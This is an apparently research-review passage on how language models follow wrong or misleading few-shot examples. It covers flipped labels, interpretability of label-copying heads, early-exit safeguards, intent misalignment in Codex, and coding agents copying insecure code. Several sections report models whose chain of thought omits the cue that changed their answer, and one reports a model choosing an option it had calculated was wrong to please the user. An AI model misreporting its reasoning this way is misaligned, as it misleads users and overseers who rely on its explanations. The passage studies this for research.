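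*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* compares three ways of using a small set of solved examples (between 3 and 150). The first puts them in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The second, ordinary fine-tuning, adjusts the weights on one example at a time. The third combines the two by fine-tuning the model on few-shot prompts, each made of earlier examples followed by a new one, and also giving it demonstrations when it is tested.

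One test used Navigate, a route-following task from BIG-Bench Hard, with "yes" and "no" swapped in both the examples and the answer key. Prompting alone did very badly. Fine-tuning did much better with the 27-billion-parameter model, and the combined method did best.

With fewer than ten examples, however, ordinary fine-tuning seemed to do better. The researchers explain that it was still closer to guessing, while the methods that used demonstrations were already solving the routes and giving the usual answer, which the reversed key counted as wrong. Fine-tuning therefore scored higher because it was worse at the task, which can also happen when a tester flips only the demonstrations.

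The combined method counts errors on every answer in the prompt, including the first, which has no demonstration before it. The model can only get that first answer right by defaulting to reversed labels, so the training must have changed its prior as well as its use of demonstrations. The result therefore doesn't measure how well a model can override its prior using the prompt alone. It does show that Gemma-2 could learn to give reversed answers from at most 150 examples.

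### Telling the model that the labels are flipped

Retraining is a lot of trouble to go to if a sentence in the prompt would do. Kossen and colleagues had found that models given many flipped demonstrations levelled off at a lower confidence than models given correct ones. They then checked whether an explanation would close the gap. Each explanation came before the demonstrations and began "In the following". They tried three wordings:

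- The "instruct" prompt stated the new mapping. For film reviews, it continued "negative means positive and positive means negative".
- The "ignore" prompt told the model to "ignore all prior knowledge".
- The "invert" prompt told it to "flip the meaning for all answers".

The explanations worked best for LLaMa-65B and Falcon-40B on SST-2, where the instruct and invert prompts especially improved performance when there were few demonstrations. As more demonstrations were added, the benefit faded and performance sometimes dipped, which the researchers think could mean that the model was losing track of the instruction. When the prompt was full, none of the three wordings worked better than no explanation, and the models still performed worse than they did with correct labels. The explanations had surprisingly little effect on LLaMa-2-70B.

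If demonstrations and explanations are both evidence about which mapping applies, the effect of an explanation should fade as demonstrations accumulate. After 50 flipped reviews, an explanation adds little. If uncertainty about the mapping was holding the models back, explanations should have helped them reach their best performance sooner, and to some extent they did.

Even after seeing dozens of flipped labels and an explicit statement of the rule, the models still did worse than with correct labels. By then they should have had little doubt about which rule applied, which suggests that the difficulty lies in applying it, in answering "negative" after working out that a review is favourable. I'm less sure of this for base models, which have no special training to follow instructions and may have treated the stated rule as one more line of text.

 

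Kossen and colleagues doubt that better wording would have worked on these models, because the models behaved so similarly with many demonstrations whichever explanation came first. They suspect that a more capable model could reverse all its answers when told to, without any demonstrations. They are unsure whether it would then learn as well from flipped demonstrations as from correct ones.

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* reports that fine-tuned Gemma-2 models improved significantly on reversed Navigate when they were warned that all the answers were flipped and told to always reply with the opposite of what they considered right. But the same warning had appeared in every training example, so the models had learned how to respond to it.

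### Chat and reasoning models given wrong examples

Current assistants usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems this way, often at length. When a faulty example changes the answer, testers can now also check whether the written reasoning refers to that example.

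In 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in the demonstrations so that the position of the right answer formed a pattern. This made the demonstrations misleading, though their labels were still correct. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option that fitted the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified their wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the rearrangement.

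Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a question with an incorrect answer in the few-shot prompt, then asked the model the same question. The prompt warned that some labels might be wrong. If the model changed its usual answer to the incorrect one, a second language model judged whether the first model's reasoning mentioned the example's influence, and merely repeating the example did not count.

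Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, acknowledged the wrong example in 49% of these cases, compared with 2% for the best non-reasoning model. Across the seven kinds of misleading cue in the study, the reasoning models changed to the suggested answer on roughly 10% to 30% of questions, though some resisted particular cues.

The models also changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as small differences in the prompt. When a cue changes only 10% of answers, a sizable share of those changes may therefore be unrelated to the cue, and a model that doesn't mention the cue in those cases isn't leaving anything out. The test also differs from a flipped-label test, because the model can copy one answer from earlier in the prompt without learning any rule. On the other hand, the warning that some labels may be wrong makes it much clearer that the user doesn't want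 the model to reproduce wrong labels.

In a related test, the demonstrations had correct labels and a black square beside each right answer, and the final question had a square beside an option that could be wrong. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted it to follow the format of the examples, so it should choose the marked option "even though my calculation shows (A) is correct". If the written reasoning is accurate, the model worked out one answer but gave another because of a guess about what the user wanted.

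### How training affects what models admit

Chua and Evans suggest that training explains much of the gap between the two kinds of model. Developers often train ordinary chat models with a reward model, which scores whole responses for how much people would like them. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers and ignored the reasoning. To see what a reward model might encourage, the researchers had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one response mentioned that a cue had influenced it. Excluding ties, GPT-4o chose the response without this mention in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model wrote them.

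This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for reward models that the researchers could not access. A comparison between two versions of one model is more direct. When the cue was a professor's opinion, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters almost never acknowledged it. A version of that model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning acknowledged the cue 48% of the time.

Later work found that reasoning models also vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with six kinds of hint, none of them a wrong few-shot example, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training and model family predicted a model's rate better than its size did. Young also cites a 2025 Anthropic study that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

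A tester who reads only the final answer will miss most acknowledgments. In a keyword search, Young found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

Training a model to resist misleading prompts can make it less likely to mention the cues that still change its answers. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, studied GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with six kinds of cue, including few-shot examples with wrong answers. The standard method trains a model to respond to a prompt containing a cue as it did to the same prompt without one. Since the original response never mentions a cue, the model also learns not to mention one.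 After this training, when a cue still changed their answers, both models acknowledged it less often than before.

The researchers' alternative rewards only the choice of answer. For each question, they sample many responses with the cue and many without it, and measure how often the model picks the suggested wrong option in each condition. A response to the prompt with the cue then gets the reward

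$$r = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{clean}})(T - p_{\text{cue}})$$

where $p_{\text{cue}}$ and $p_{\text{clean}}$ are the two rates, and $T$ is 1 if the response picks the suggested option and 0 if it does not. If the rates are 40% and 5%, a response that picks the suggested option gets −0.21 and any other gets +0.14. The formula ignores the reasoning, so the model loses nothing by mentioning the cue.

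Imran and colleagues trained the models on one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on the other five as well. On Llama, the two methods were about equally effective at reducing the influence of those five cues. On GPT-OSS, only the new method reduced their influence on average. The new method did not significantly lower the rate of acknowledgment for any of the five, including the wrong few-shot examples.

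The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which is so difficult that the untrained models scored only 13% and 11% without any cue. A model that is mostly guessing has no firm answer for a wrong example to change, and with only one sampled response per prompt, some of its answers will change by chance. Easier questions would show more clearly whether the wrong examples had misled the models.

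## Looking inside the model for the correct answer

A model's written reasoning often omits the cue that changed its answer. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and answering. Several groups have done this with prompts whose examples had wrong labels, and found signs of the correct answer in the intermediate layers of models that then answered incorrectly. Whether these signs show that the model "knew" the correct answer depends on what each method can detect.

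### Five methods and terms

A transformer processes a prompt in layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called its residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. The other main part of a layer, the MLP, transforms each token's numbers separately.

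An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more probable as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares this to a nearest-neighbour search within the prompt, and suggests that large models have heads that match abstract features as well as exact tokens. When the model has to label a favourable film review, such a head could find the earlier favourable reviews and copy their labels, even if those labels are wrong.

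The logit lens shows what a model would answer if it stopped after a given layer. It applies the model's last decoding step to an intermediate residual stream:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream of the last token after layer $\ell$, LayerNorm rescales it, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns it into a score for every possible next token. A probe is an alternative that needs training. Researchers fit a small classifier to read some fact from $h_\ell$.

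Ablation disables a component, often by setting its output to zero, to see what the model does without it. The method is crude because zeroing a head whose output is normally far from zero gives later layers unfamiliar input, which may itself lower performance.

Activation patching runs the model on two prompts and copies a component's output from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a clean prompt into a corrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the normal behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. A component can be sufficient without being necessary if others do the same job. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

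### The layer where accuracy diverges

*Overthinking the Truth*, by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, is the fullest study of wrong labels that uses these methods. They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 classification datasets, giving up to 40 demonstrations and measuring calibrated accuracy. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J scored 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. It scored 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were wrong.

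The researchers then applied the logit lens to every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after correct and permuted labels. Beyond a certain depth, which they call the critical layer, accuracy kept rising after correct labels but fell after permuted ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split occurred between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

With permuted labels, GPT-J was more accurate when stopped after layer 16 than when run in full on all but one of the 14 datasets. Llama-2-7B did better after layer 19 than at the end on all 14. The researchers call this "overthinking".

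To find the cause, the researchers removed either the attention heads or the MLPs from the late layers. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets, in per cent.

| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Without late heads | Without late MLPs | Correct labels, full model | Without late heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
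| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

For GPT-J, the late heads account for nearly all of the effect, since removing the late layers entirely gives almost the same score (47.7%) as removing only these heads. When the labels are correct, removing the heads lowers the score by only about a point.

Permuted labels lower GPT-NeoX's accuracy by 16 points, but removing its late heads slightly reduces accuracy, and removing its late layers raises it by an average of only 0.9 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5. The study reports that removing late layers helps every model it tested, but the gain for GPT-NeoX could easily be noise. The evidence for the late-head explanation therefore comes mostly from GPT-J.

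Even for GPT-J, the recovered accuracy is modest. Guessing would average about 36%, judging by the number of classes in each dataset. After permuted labels, GPT-J is close to that level with all its heads and about 11 points above it without the late heads. After correct labels, it is 29 points above guessing. The middle layers favour the right answer more often than chance, but far from always.

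Late layers may also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when every demonstration was correct.

### Heads that copy labels

The researchers next looked for individual heads responsible for the copying. A "false induction head", as they define it, attends to the labels of earlier demonstrations, prefers labels that follow inputs of the same class as the question, and makes those labels more probable. They scored each head $h$ on the first two properties:

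$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\ \text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i:\ \text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

where $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention that the head gives to demonstration $i$'s label when the model processes question $x$, and $C$ is the number of classes. In the film-review prompt, suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to each label after a favourable review and 5% to each label after an unfavourable one. For a favourable question, its score is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

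The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, were chosen using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. Setting these heads to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with permuted labels, averaged over the 14 datasets, and barely affected accuracy with correct labels. Setting five random heads to zero had little effect. On the toy dataset, the selected heads raised the score of the permuted label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one. For random sets of five heads, this difference averaged about zero.

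The heads were chosen using a toy dataset but also matter on real ones, which is good evidence that they copy labels in general. However, removing them left about 60% of the gap, and the results were uneven. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the heads closed 15% of the gap on average but widened it on ETHOS and SICK (a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another).

A likely reason why five heads are not enough is that the work is spread over many more. Gao and Gao traced the process in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, mainly with arbitrary labels such as foo and bar. In Qwen3-4B it runs roughly as follows:

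1. As the model reads the demonstrations, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the position of the label after it.
2. At the question, about ninety heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes, and copy the labels whose classes match.
3. About two dozen other heads lower the score of the most recent label, which counteracts the model's recency bias.

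No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer's score, so a clear preference has to come from several heads together. To check what the label positions store, the researchers replaced the sentence in one demonstration and kept its label. A sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats on prompts with six demonstrations. A different sentence of the same class changed it by only 0.08 nats, so the sentence affected the answer almost entirely through its class.

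When the labels are ordinary words, heads of the same types produce the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, while the part that depends on the words' meaning comes from outside this circuit. On this account, a model given the four flipped film reviews identifies the fifth as favourable, matches it with the earlier favourable ones and copies their label, "negative". These steps don't require the model to represent "negative" as a mistake, and they also work for foo and bar, where no label is wrong.

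*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds that different attention heads matter most for recognising a task and for learning its mapping, a distinction similar to Pan and colleagues'. The recognition heads attend more to the demonstrated labels, and the learning heads attend more to the question.

### Adding one to the right sum

With flipped sentiment labels, it is hard to tell whether a model used the right answer to produce the wrong one. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a task where the wrong answer is always the right answer plus one. Their prompts contain sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by a new sum such as 3 + 3.

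Six models from five developers learned to add the extra one, and more examples made them more reliable. Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples. The correct response to the new sum was never one of the example answers, so the models could not have succeeded by copying one.

The researchers used a form of activation patching to trace the extra one through Gemma-2-9B, and found three groups of heads. They propose that the groups work together like this:

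- At the answer in each example, "previous token" heads attend back to the equals sign, where the model had already computed the ordinary sum. They register the difference between that sum and the answer in the prompt.
- At the equals sign of the new sum, "function induction" heads attend to the earlier answers, retrieve this difference and write the instruction to add one.
- "Consolidation" heads in the last two layers combine the results into a final answer.

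The function induction heads do different parts of the task. For instance, one promotes the number just above the input, one suppresses the input itself, and another promotes all digits larger than the input. When the researchers added the outputs of nine such heads to a prompt that repeated numbers (2 = 2, 3 = ), together they favoured the next number up.

In the main test, the researchers disabled six function induction heads by replacing their outputs with those from a prompt of ordinary sums. With 16 examples, the full model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. After the replacement, it gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Replacing six random heads made little difference.

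This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can compute the right answer on the way to a wrong one. Apart from the six heads, the model was still processing a prompt full of wrong sums, yet it produced the correct sum. That sum was available because it is an intermediate step: the model needs 6 to reach 7. Its presence therefore doesn't suggest that the model had any reservation about the final answer.

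Ye and colleagues found that the model also uses these six heads in tasks that don't involve errors, including the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and addition in base 8. In base 8, 13 + 35 is 50, because digits carry at 8 instead of 10. With the six heads disabled, Gemma-2 gave the base-10 digits for all 300 base-8 sums in one analysis.

Disabling the heads to stop copied errors would therefore also damage the model's ability to learn legitimate but unusual rules. The intact model was not very good at base-8 addition, so the loss there is smaller than it might appear. On the two kinds of sum that need a correction, it failed to make the right correction in 84% and 83% of cases. But base-8 sums look like mistakes to anyone who has not been told the convention, and disabling the heads cannot separate copying errors from following an unusual rule.

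### One wrong example among several

On familiar tasks, such as judging film reviews or adding numbers, a model can often answer correctly without any examples in the prompt. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose tasks that a model could not do without examples, such as inferring which arithmetic operation the examples use, and corrupted one example. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. It fell even when the prompt had seven correct examples and one wrong one. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the corrupted example 81% of the time.

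Probes detected both the correct and the corrupted rule in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed almost no confidence in either until the late layers. By the end, one corrupted example had lowered the probability of the correct rule from 53% to 39% and raised that of the corrupted rule from zero to 22%. Masking a small number of the heads that the researchers identified improved performance by over 10%.

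A researcher who probed only for the correct rule would have found it, and might have concluded that the model represented it as the correct one. But a probe for the corrupted rule would also have succeeded. Jiao and colleagues note that probes can show where a model encodes information but not when it uses it.

The late components responsible may also differ between models. Removing GPT-J's late MLPs hardly helped, but *When Context Misleads* (2026) found late-layer MLP neurons that become more active after misleading demonstrations and directly favour the answer those demonstrations suggest. The strongest candidates were in layers 33 to 35. Replacing their activations shifted the model towards the true answer, although the researchers caution that this does not mean the neurons alone are responsible for in-context learning. They also report that larger Qwen3 models were better at ordinary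 in-context learning and more likely to choose the misleading answer.

### Eight demonstrations with the same label

Liu makes the bolder claim that the model computes the right answer and the upper layers then override it. The claim is about the prompts mentioned earlier, in which all eight demonstrations are labelled "cat" and models then rarely recognise a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens gave "dog" as the more probable answer nearly 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, and 0% of the time by layer 14.

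The control condition casts doubt on this. With balanced labels, the lens also scored nearly 100% in the same layers, yet the model's final accuracy was only 49%. Because Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every input would score just as well without distinguishing dogs from cats. Liu did check that final answers collapse in the same way when the two labels are swapped, but that does not rule out a constant bias towards "dog" in the middle layers. Scoring the lens on descriptions of cats would show whether there is one.

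The patching experiment is more convincing, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Liu took the attention outputs of three layers in Pythia-1B from a prompt with balanced labels and copied them into the prompt where every label was "cat". The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, compared with 44.3% for the balanced prompt, so the patch recovered 98.4% of the difference. This shows where the labels influence the answer, but not that the "cat" prompt had produced the right answer internally, because the patch brought in outputs from a prompt that contained correct "dog" labels.

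The performance that the patch restored was also poor. Even with balanced labels, Pythia-1B recognised only 56% of dogs, and two other models did no better. Models that can barely tell dogs from cats are poorly suited to testing for a suppressed correct answer. The averages varied widely between runs, and each main task had just ten test items per class.

Most of the collapse in Pythia-1B's accuracy may be a bias towards the repeated label. Calibration raised its accuracy after all-"cat" prompts from 0% to 60%, slightly above its uncalibrated score with balanced labels. Liu counts the remaining 40 points as an effect that calibration cannot remove, but that seems to treat 100% as the normal score. One correct "dog" example in the last position raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example in the first position had no effect. But all the test items were dogs, so a model that merely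 repeated the latest label would also score 100%.

"Cat" is also a reasonable answer to infer from the prompt, because all eight entries had that label. Liu accepts that a Bayesian learner would take identical labels as strong evidence that the answer is always the same.

Liu replies with a second condition, which draws the labels from five meaningless words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb). These labels don't indicate any single answer, so Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat them as uninformative and return to "dog". Four models instead gave the five words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%.

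But the labels carry information, because they show what sort of word comes after a description. After eight nonsense words, a person continuing the text would hardly expect "dog" either. The experiment is good evidence that models take their possible answers from the demonstrations, as Min and colleagues found, but it doesn't show whether the models lose track of what the description means.

### Stopping early as a safeguard

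If late layers bring in the wrong labels, a developer could have the model answer from an earlier layer. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) developed a method that chooses which layer to stop at for each question. Work on it dates from October 2025.

After each layer in the second half of the model, the method uses the logit lens to find the most probable label. If that label's probability exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, the method stops and returns it as the answer. If no layer gives a label a probability above $\lambda$, the method discards the demonstrations and uses the model's zero-shot answer. The method excludes layers in the first half because they often gave wrong answers a high probability.

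The method sets the threshold using data with known answers. For each question, it compares the error with demonstrations to the error without them:

$$\ell_c = \ell(\bar{y}_\lambda(x, c), y) - \ell(\hat{y}(x), y)$$

where $\bar{y}_\lambda(x, c)$ is the answer that the method gives with context $c$, $\hat{y}(x)$ is the zero-shot answer, and $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 when the demonstrations spoil an answer that would have been right, −1 when they correct one that would have been wrong, and 0 when they make no difference. The method then picks a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the average on similar data below a limit $\epsilon$ set by the user. In tests on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, the average stayed within the limit when half the prompts had permuted labels, and also with other mixtures.

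This guarantee limits only the average loss, so gains from correct demonstrations can offset losses from wrong ones. Suppose correct demonstrations raise accuracy by 20 points and permuted ones lower it by 25. An even mixture of the two has an average loss of 0.025, which is within a limit of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover wrong demonstrations on their own. Even a more cautious version of the method sometimes exceeded the limit with wrong demonstrations alone.

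The method also assumes that the zero-shot answer is a safe fallback. This was reasonable in the classification tests because the instructions defined the labels. For example, one prompt told the model to output "river" for world news and "stone" for sport, so demonstrations with permuted labels contradicted the instructions. But the zero-shot answer is wrong at the complaints desk from the first section, where "positive" means that a complaint is present. There, a threshold set on ordinary film reviews could make the model ignore correct demonstrations.

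### What a decodable answer proves

*Overthinking the Truth* starts from the conjecture that a model given wrong labels "knows" the right answer but "says" the wrong one. Its results show that the middle layers often contain information about the right answer. The researchers argue that the logit lens is a stricter test than a probe because it reads information along a direction the model uses to decode its final output. This is a fair point, since a trained probe can find information in the residual stream that has no effect on the output.

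But a successful reading from the lens doesn't show that later layers use the information either. *COMPASS* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, draws on earlier findings that researchers can decode properties such as truthfulness from many attention heads, but it reports that only a few heads change the answer when researchers intervene on them. The off-by-one experiment provides this stronger evidence of use, since changing six heads made the model give the right sum.

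Stopping early no longer beat guessing when *Overthinking the Truth* gave incorrect demonstrations on SST-2 and replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The right answer was decodable only when the label was a word whose ordinary meaning fitted the review. The simplest explanation is that the middle layers carry the semantic prior and the later layers add information from the demonstrations.

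If that explanation is right, the lens readings at the complaints desk should also be "positive" for a rave review in the middle layers and "negative" at the end. There, however, the late layers would be correcting the answer. Someone who saw only the readings could not tell whether the model had abandoned a correct answer or an assumption that did not apply.

A model that reliably labels favourable reviews "negative" must have distinguished them from unfavourable ones, so the review's sentiment should be somewhere in its activations whichever explanation of the behaviour is correct. Decoding that sentiment, as distinct from the label, would therefore not show which explanation is correct.

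To show that a model represents a label as wrong, researchers would need to find a signal that responds to the mistake itself. The previous-token heads in off-by-one addition come closest to this, since they seem to register that an answer differs from the ordinary sum. However, the model needs that difference to apply the off-by-one rule, and a prompt of correct base-8 sums would also contain answers that differ from the ordinary sums.

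A better test would compare prompts with identical flipped labels, where some say the labels were deliberately redefined and others make clear that someone entered them by mistake. A probe that separated these prompts might only be detecting the wording, so researchers would have to check it on new wordings, then change the signal it detects inside the model to see whether the answer changes. A positive result would also be evidence about whether the model meets Chen and colleagues' definition of intent misalignment. Nobody appears to have published such a test for flipped labels.

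## Testing whether the model could have given the intended answer

Finding a signal of error inside a model requires access to its activations, which companies rarely give for their commercial models. A tester can apply Chen and colleagues' definition of intent misalignment without this access, by changing the prompt or training the model a little further and then comparing the answers.

### What the definition requires

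Chen and colleagues wanted to find problems in Codex that would persist, or get worse, as models improved. Earlier writers had called a model "intent aligned" if it intends to do what its user wants, but it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. They therefore wrote a definition in terms of abilities. A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and it is capable of both

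- outputting A instead, and
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

If a model gives answer B when the user wants A, it may be unable to output A, in which case it is just bad at the task. It may also be unable to tell when a user wants A and when a user wants B, and give B only because it can't work out what this user wants. Chen and colleagues offer having both abilities as sufficient conditions for calling such a model misaligned, so lacking one of them doesn't show that a model is aligned.

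A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task with a better prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than it saw in pretraining, or by altering its internals. The technique has to bring out an ability the model already has, not add a new one. One such technique would be removing GPT-J's late attention heads, which raised its accuracy when the labels in the prompt were permuted.

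A tester can also infer that a model can do X if it can do another task, Y, that requires X. A score far below chance after flipped labels is therefore evidence that the model could have sorted the reviews correctly.

Fine-tuning is the least strict of these tests. Almost any fine-tuning set is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, but a few thousand examples may still teach the model a skill instead of revealing one it already had. The definition gives no way to tell these cases apart. Evidence from prompting is safer because prompting doesn't change the weights.

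### Buggy solutions before a new problem

The Codex experiment used 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, each with a written description and tests for solutions. The researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug for 30 of the problems.

Each prompt ended with a new problem for Codex to solve. In two versions of the prompt, three solved problems drawn from the 30 came first, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy. A third version had no earlier solutions. Some prompts also had a comment just before the new problem with an instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

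Most of the bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, let the program run but made it give the wrong answer. In one printed example, a function should sort the letters of each word in a sentence. The buggy version uses the variable `s` instead of `i`, so it sorts the whole sentence every time.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The comment helped a little but did not eliminate the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no earlier solutions than with correct ones, so part of the gap exists because correct solutions help.

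Unlike flipped labels, these bugs don't follow a common rule. A model cannot apply a typo from one function to an unrelated function, so it must be responding to something more general, perhaps the overall quality of the code. The experiment is therefore a less strict test of copying than the film-review prompt, but the intended answer is clearer, because people who ask for a function almost always want one that works.

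### What the experiment left open

Codex's better results after correct solutions show that it could write better code. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether it could tell users who want correct code from users who want bugs. They assumed that the model "could easily be fine-tuned to detect such an instruction".

The assumption is surely true, but it proves very little, because developers could train almost any language model to detect a fixed comment. To measure the ability directly, the researchers would have needed a prompt in which the user wants bugs, for instance to make exercises for a debugging class. If Codex wrote more bugs when asked for them than when asked for correct code, that would show it could tell the two requests apart.

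The growth of the gap with model size is also hard to interpret, because a model that solves few problems can drop by only a few points. With no earlier solutions in the prompt, Codex solved 13.2% of HumanEval problems at 300 million parameters and 28.8% at 12 billion. If buggy examples made every model fail a quarter of the problems it would otherwise solve, the gap would be 3.3 points for the smaller model and 7.2 for the larger, although both would be equally susceptible.

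The choice of measure can change which model seems more affected by an error in the prompt. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reversed a single operator in the first part of a HumanEval solution, such as changing a plus to a minus, and had models finish the program. The pass rate of CodeGen, an open code model, fell from 43.0% to 0.7% at 350 million parameters and from 54.9% to 3.1% at 2 billion. The larger model lost more percentage points but kept about 6% of its original pass rate, compared with under 2% for the smaller one.

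Another objection is that the model might fail because the prompt is unusual. If Codex had never seen anything like three buggy solutions in a row, it might be unable to write good code after them, and then it would not be capable of A in that situation. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because Codex learned from GitHub, which contains plenty of poor code, and they designed the bugs to resemble common mistakes.

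This reply is reasonable for each bug on its own, but three faulty answers to three tidy exercises must be much rarer. Not all of the bugs were subtle, either. As printed, the sample prompt's function for listing prime numbers ends in a conditional expression with no `else`, which is a syntax error in Python. A control with strange but correct code would have helped settle the question, and later experiments have included a similar one.

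### Newer models still copy flaws

The effect persists in the coding agents of 2026, at least for security flaws. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed pieces of security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and had agents write replacements. They built 20 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. An agent succeeded if the project built and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer triggered it.

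The success rates of all five agents were 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure. The agent running GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 91% to 42%. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the effect too. In a second experiment, three agents wrote new web applications beside finished ones. The average gap was only 7.8 points, perhaps because the agents didn't need to read the finished code to do the task.

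Instructions helped more than the comment had helped Codex. The gaps on the C and C++ tasks were 11 to 32 points with either a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code or a general reminder about security. An instruction to follow the project's style widened the gaps to between 39 and 55 points.

The reminder is also better evidence of ability than the 91% score, because an agent surrounded by secure code may succeed by copying a safety check that it would not have thought of itself. With the insecure code unchanged, the reminder alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 68%. So in roughly a quarter of its runs, the agent could have written secure code but by default did not.

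Sun and colleagues also came closer to measuring what the Codex study had assumed. They took insecure code three of the agents had written and asked each agent whether its code contained bugs. The agents named the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited similar flawed code elsewhere in the project in 75% to 79% of cases.

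An agent can notice a flaw without knowing what the user wants, but hardly anyone wants a memory error that an attacker can exploit. A bigger problem is that the researchers asked the question only of agents whose code had the flaw, so we can't tell how often agents would have reported a flaw that was not there. The agents' explanations are even weaker evidence, since models often misreport what influenced them.

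### Misled or thrown off

Several of these experiments address the objection that bad code merely confuses a model. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took faulty code that had been disabled by turning it into comments and placed it near a gap in a Python file. They then had two programming assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gap. Across GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of outputs with the original defect rose by an average of 21% to 25% compared with files that had no such comment.

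The control was sound code of the same length from elsewhere, also inserted as a comment. It consistently led to fewer defects than the faulty code, so the fault itself made a difference. In Copilot, when the inserted code came before the gap, the control led to about as many defects as no insertion. In the other cases, the control often changed the number of defects, which suggests that some of the effect comes from the disruption of inserting any code. Telling the assistants not to refer to the commented-out code reduced defects by at most 21.84%.

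Sun and colleagues likewise found small, inconsistent changes when the neighbouring applications had only flaws that could not occur in the new one. If insecure code simply confused the agents, these irrelevant flaws should have done more harm.

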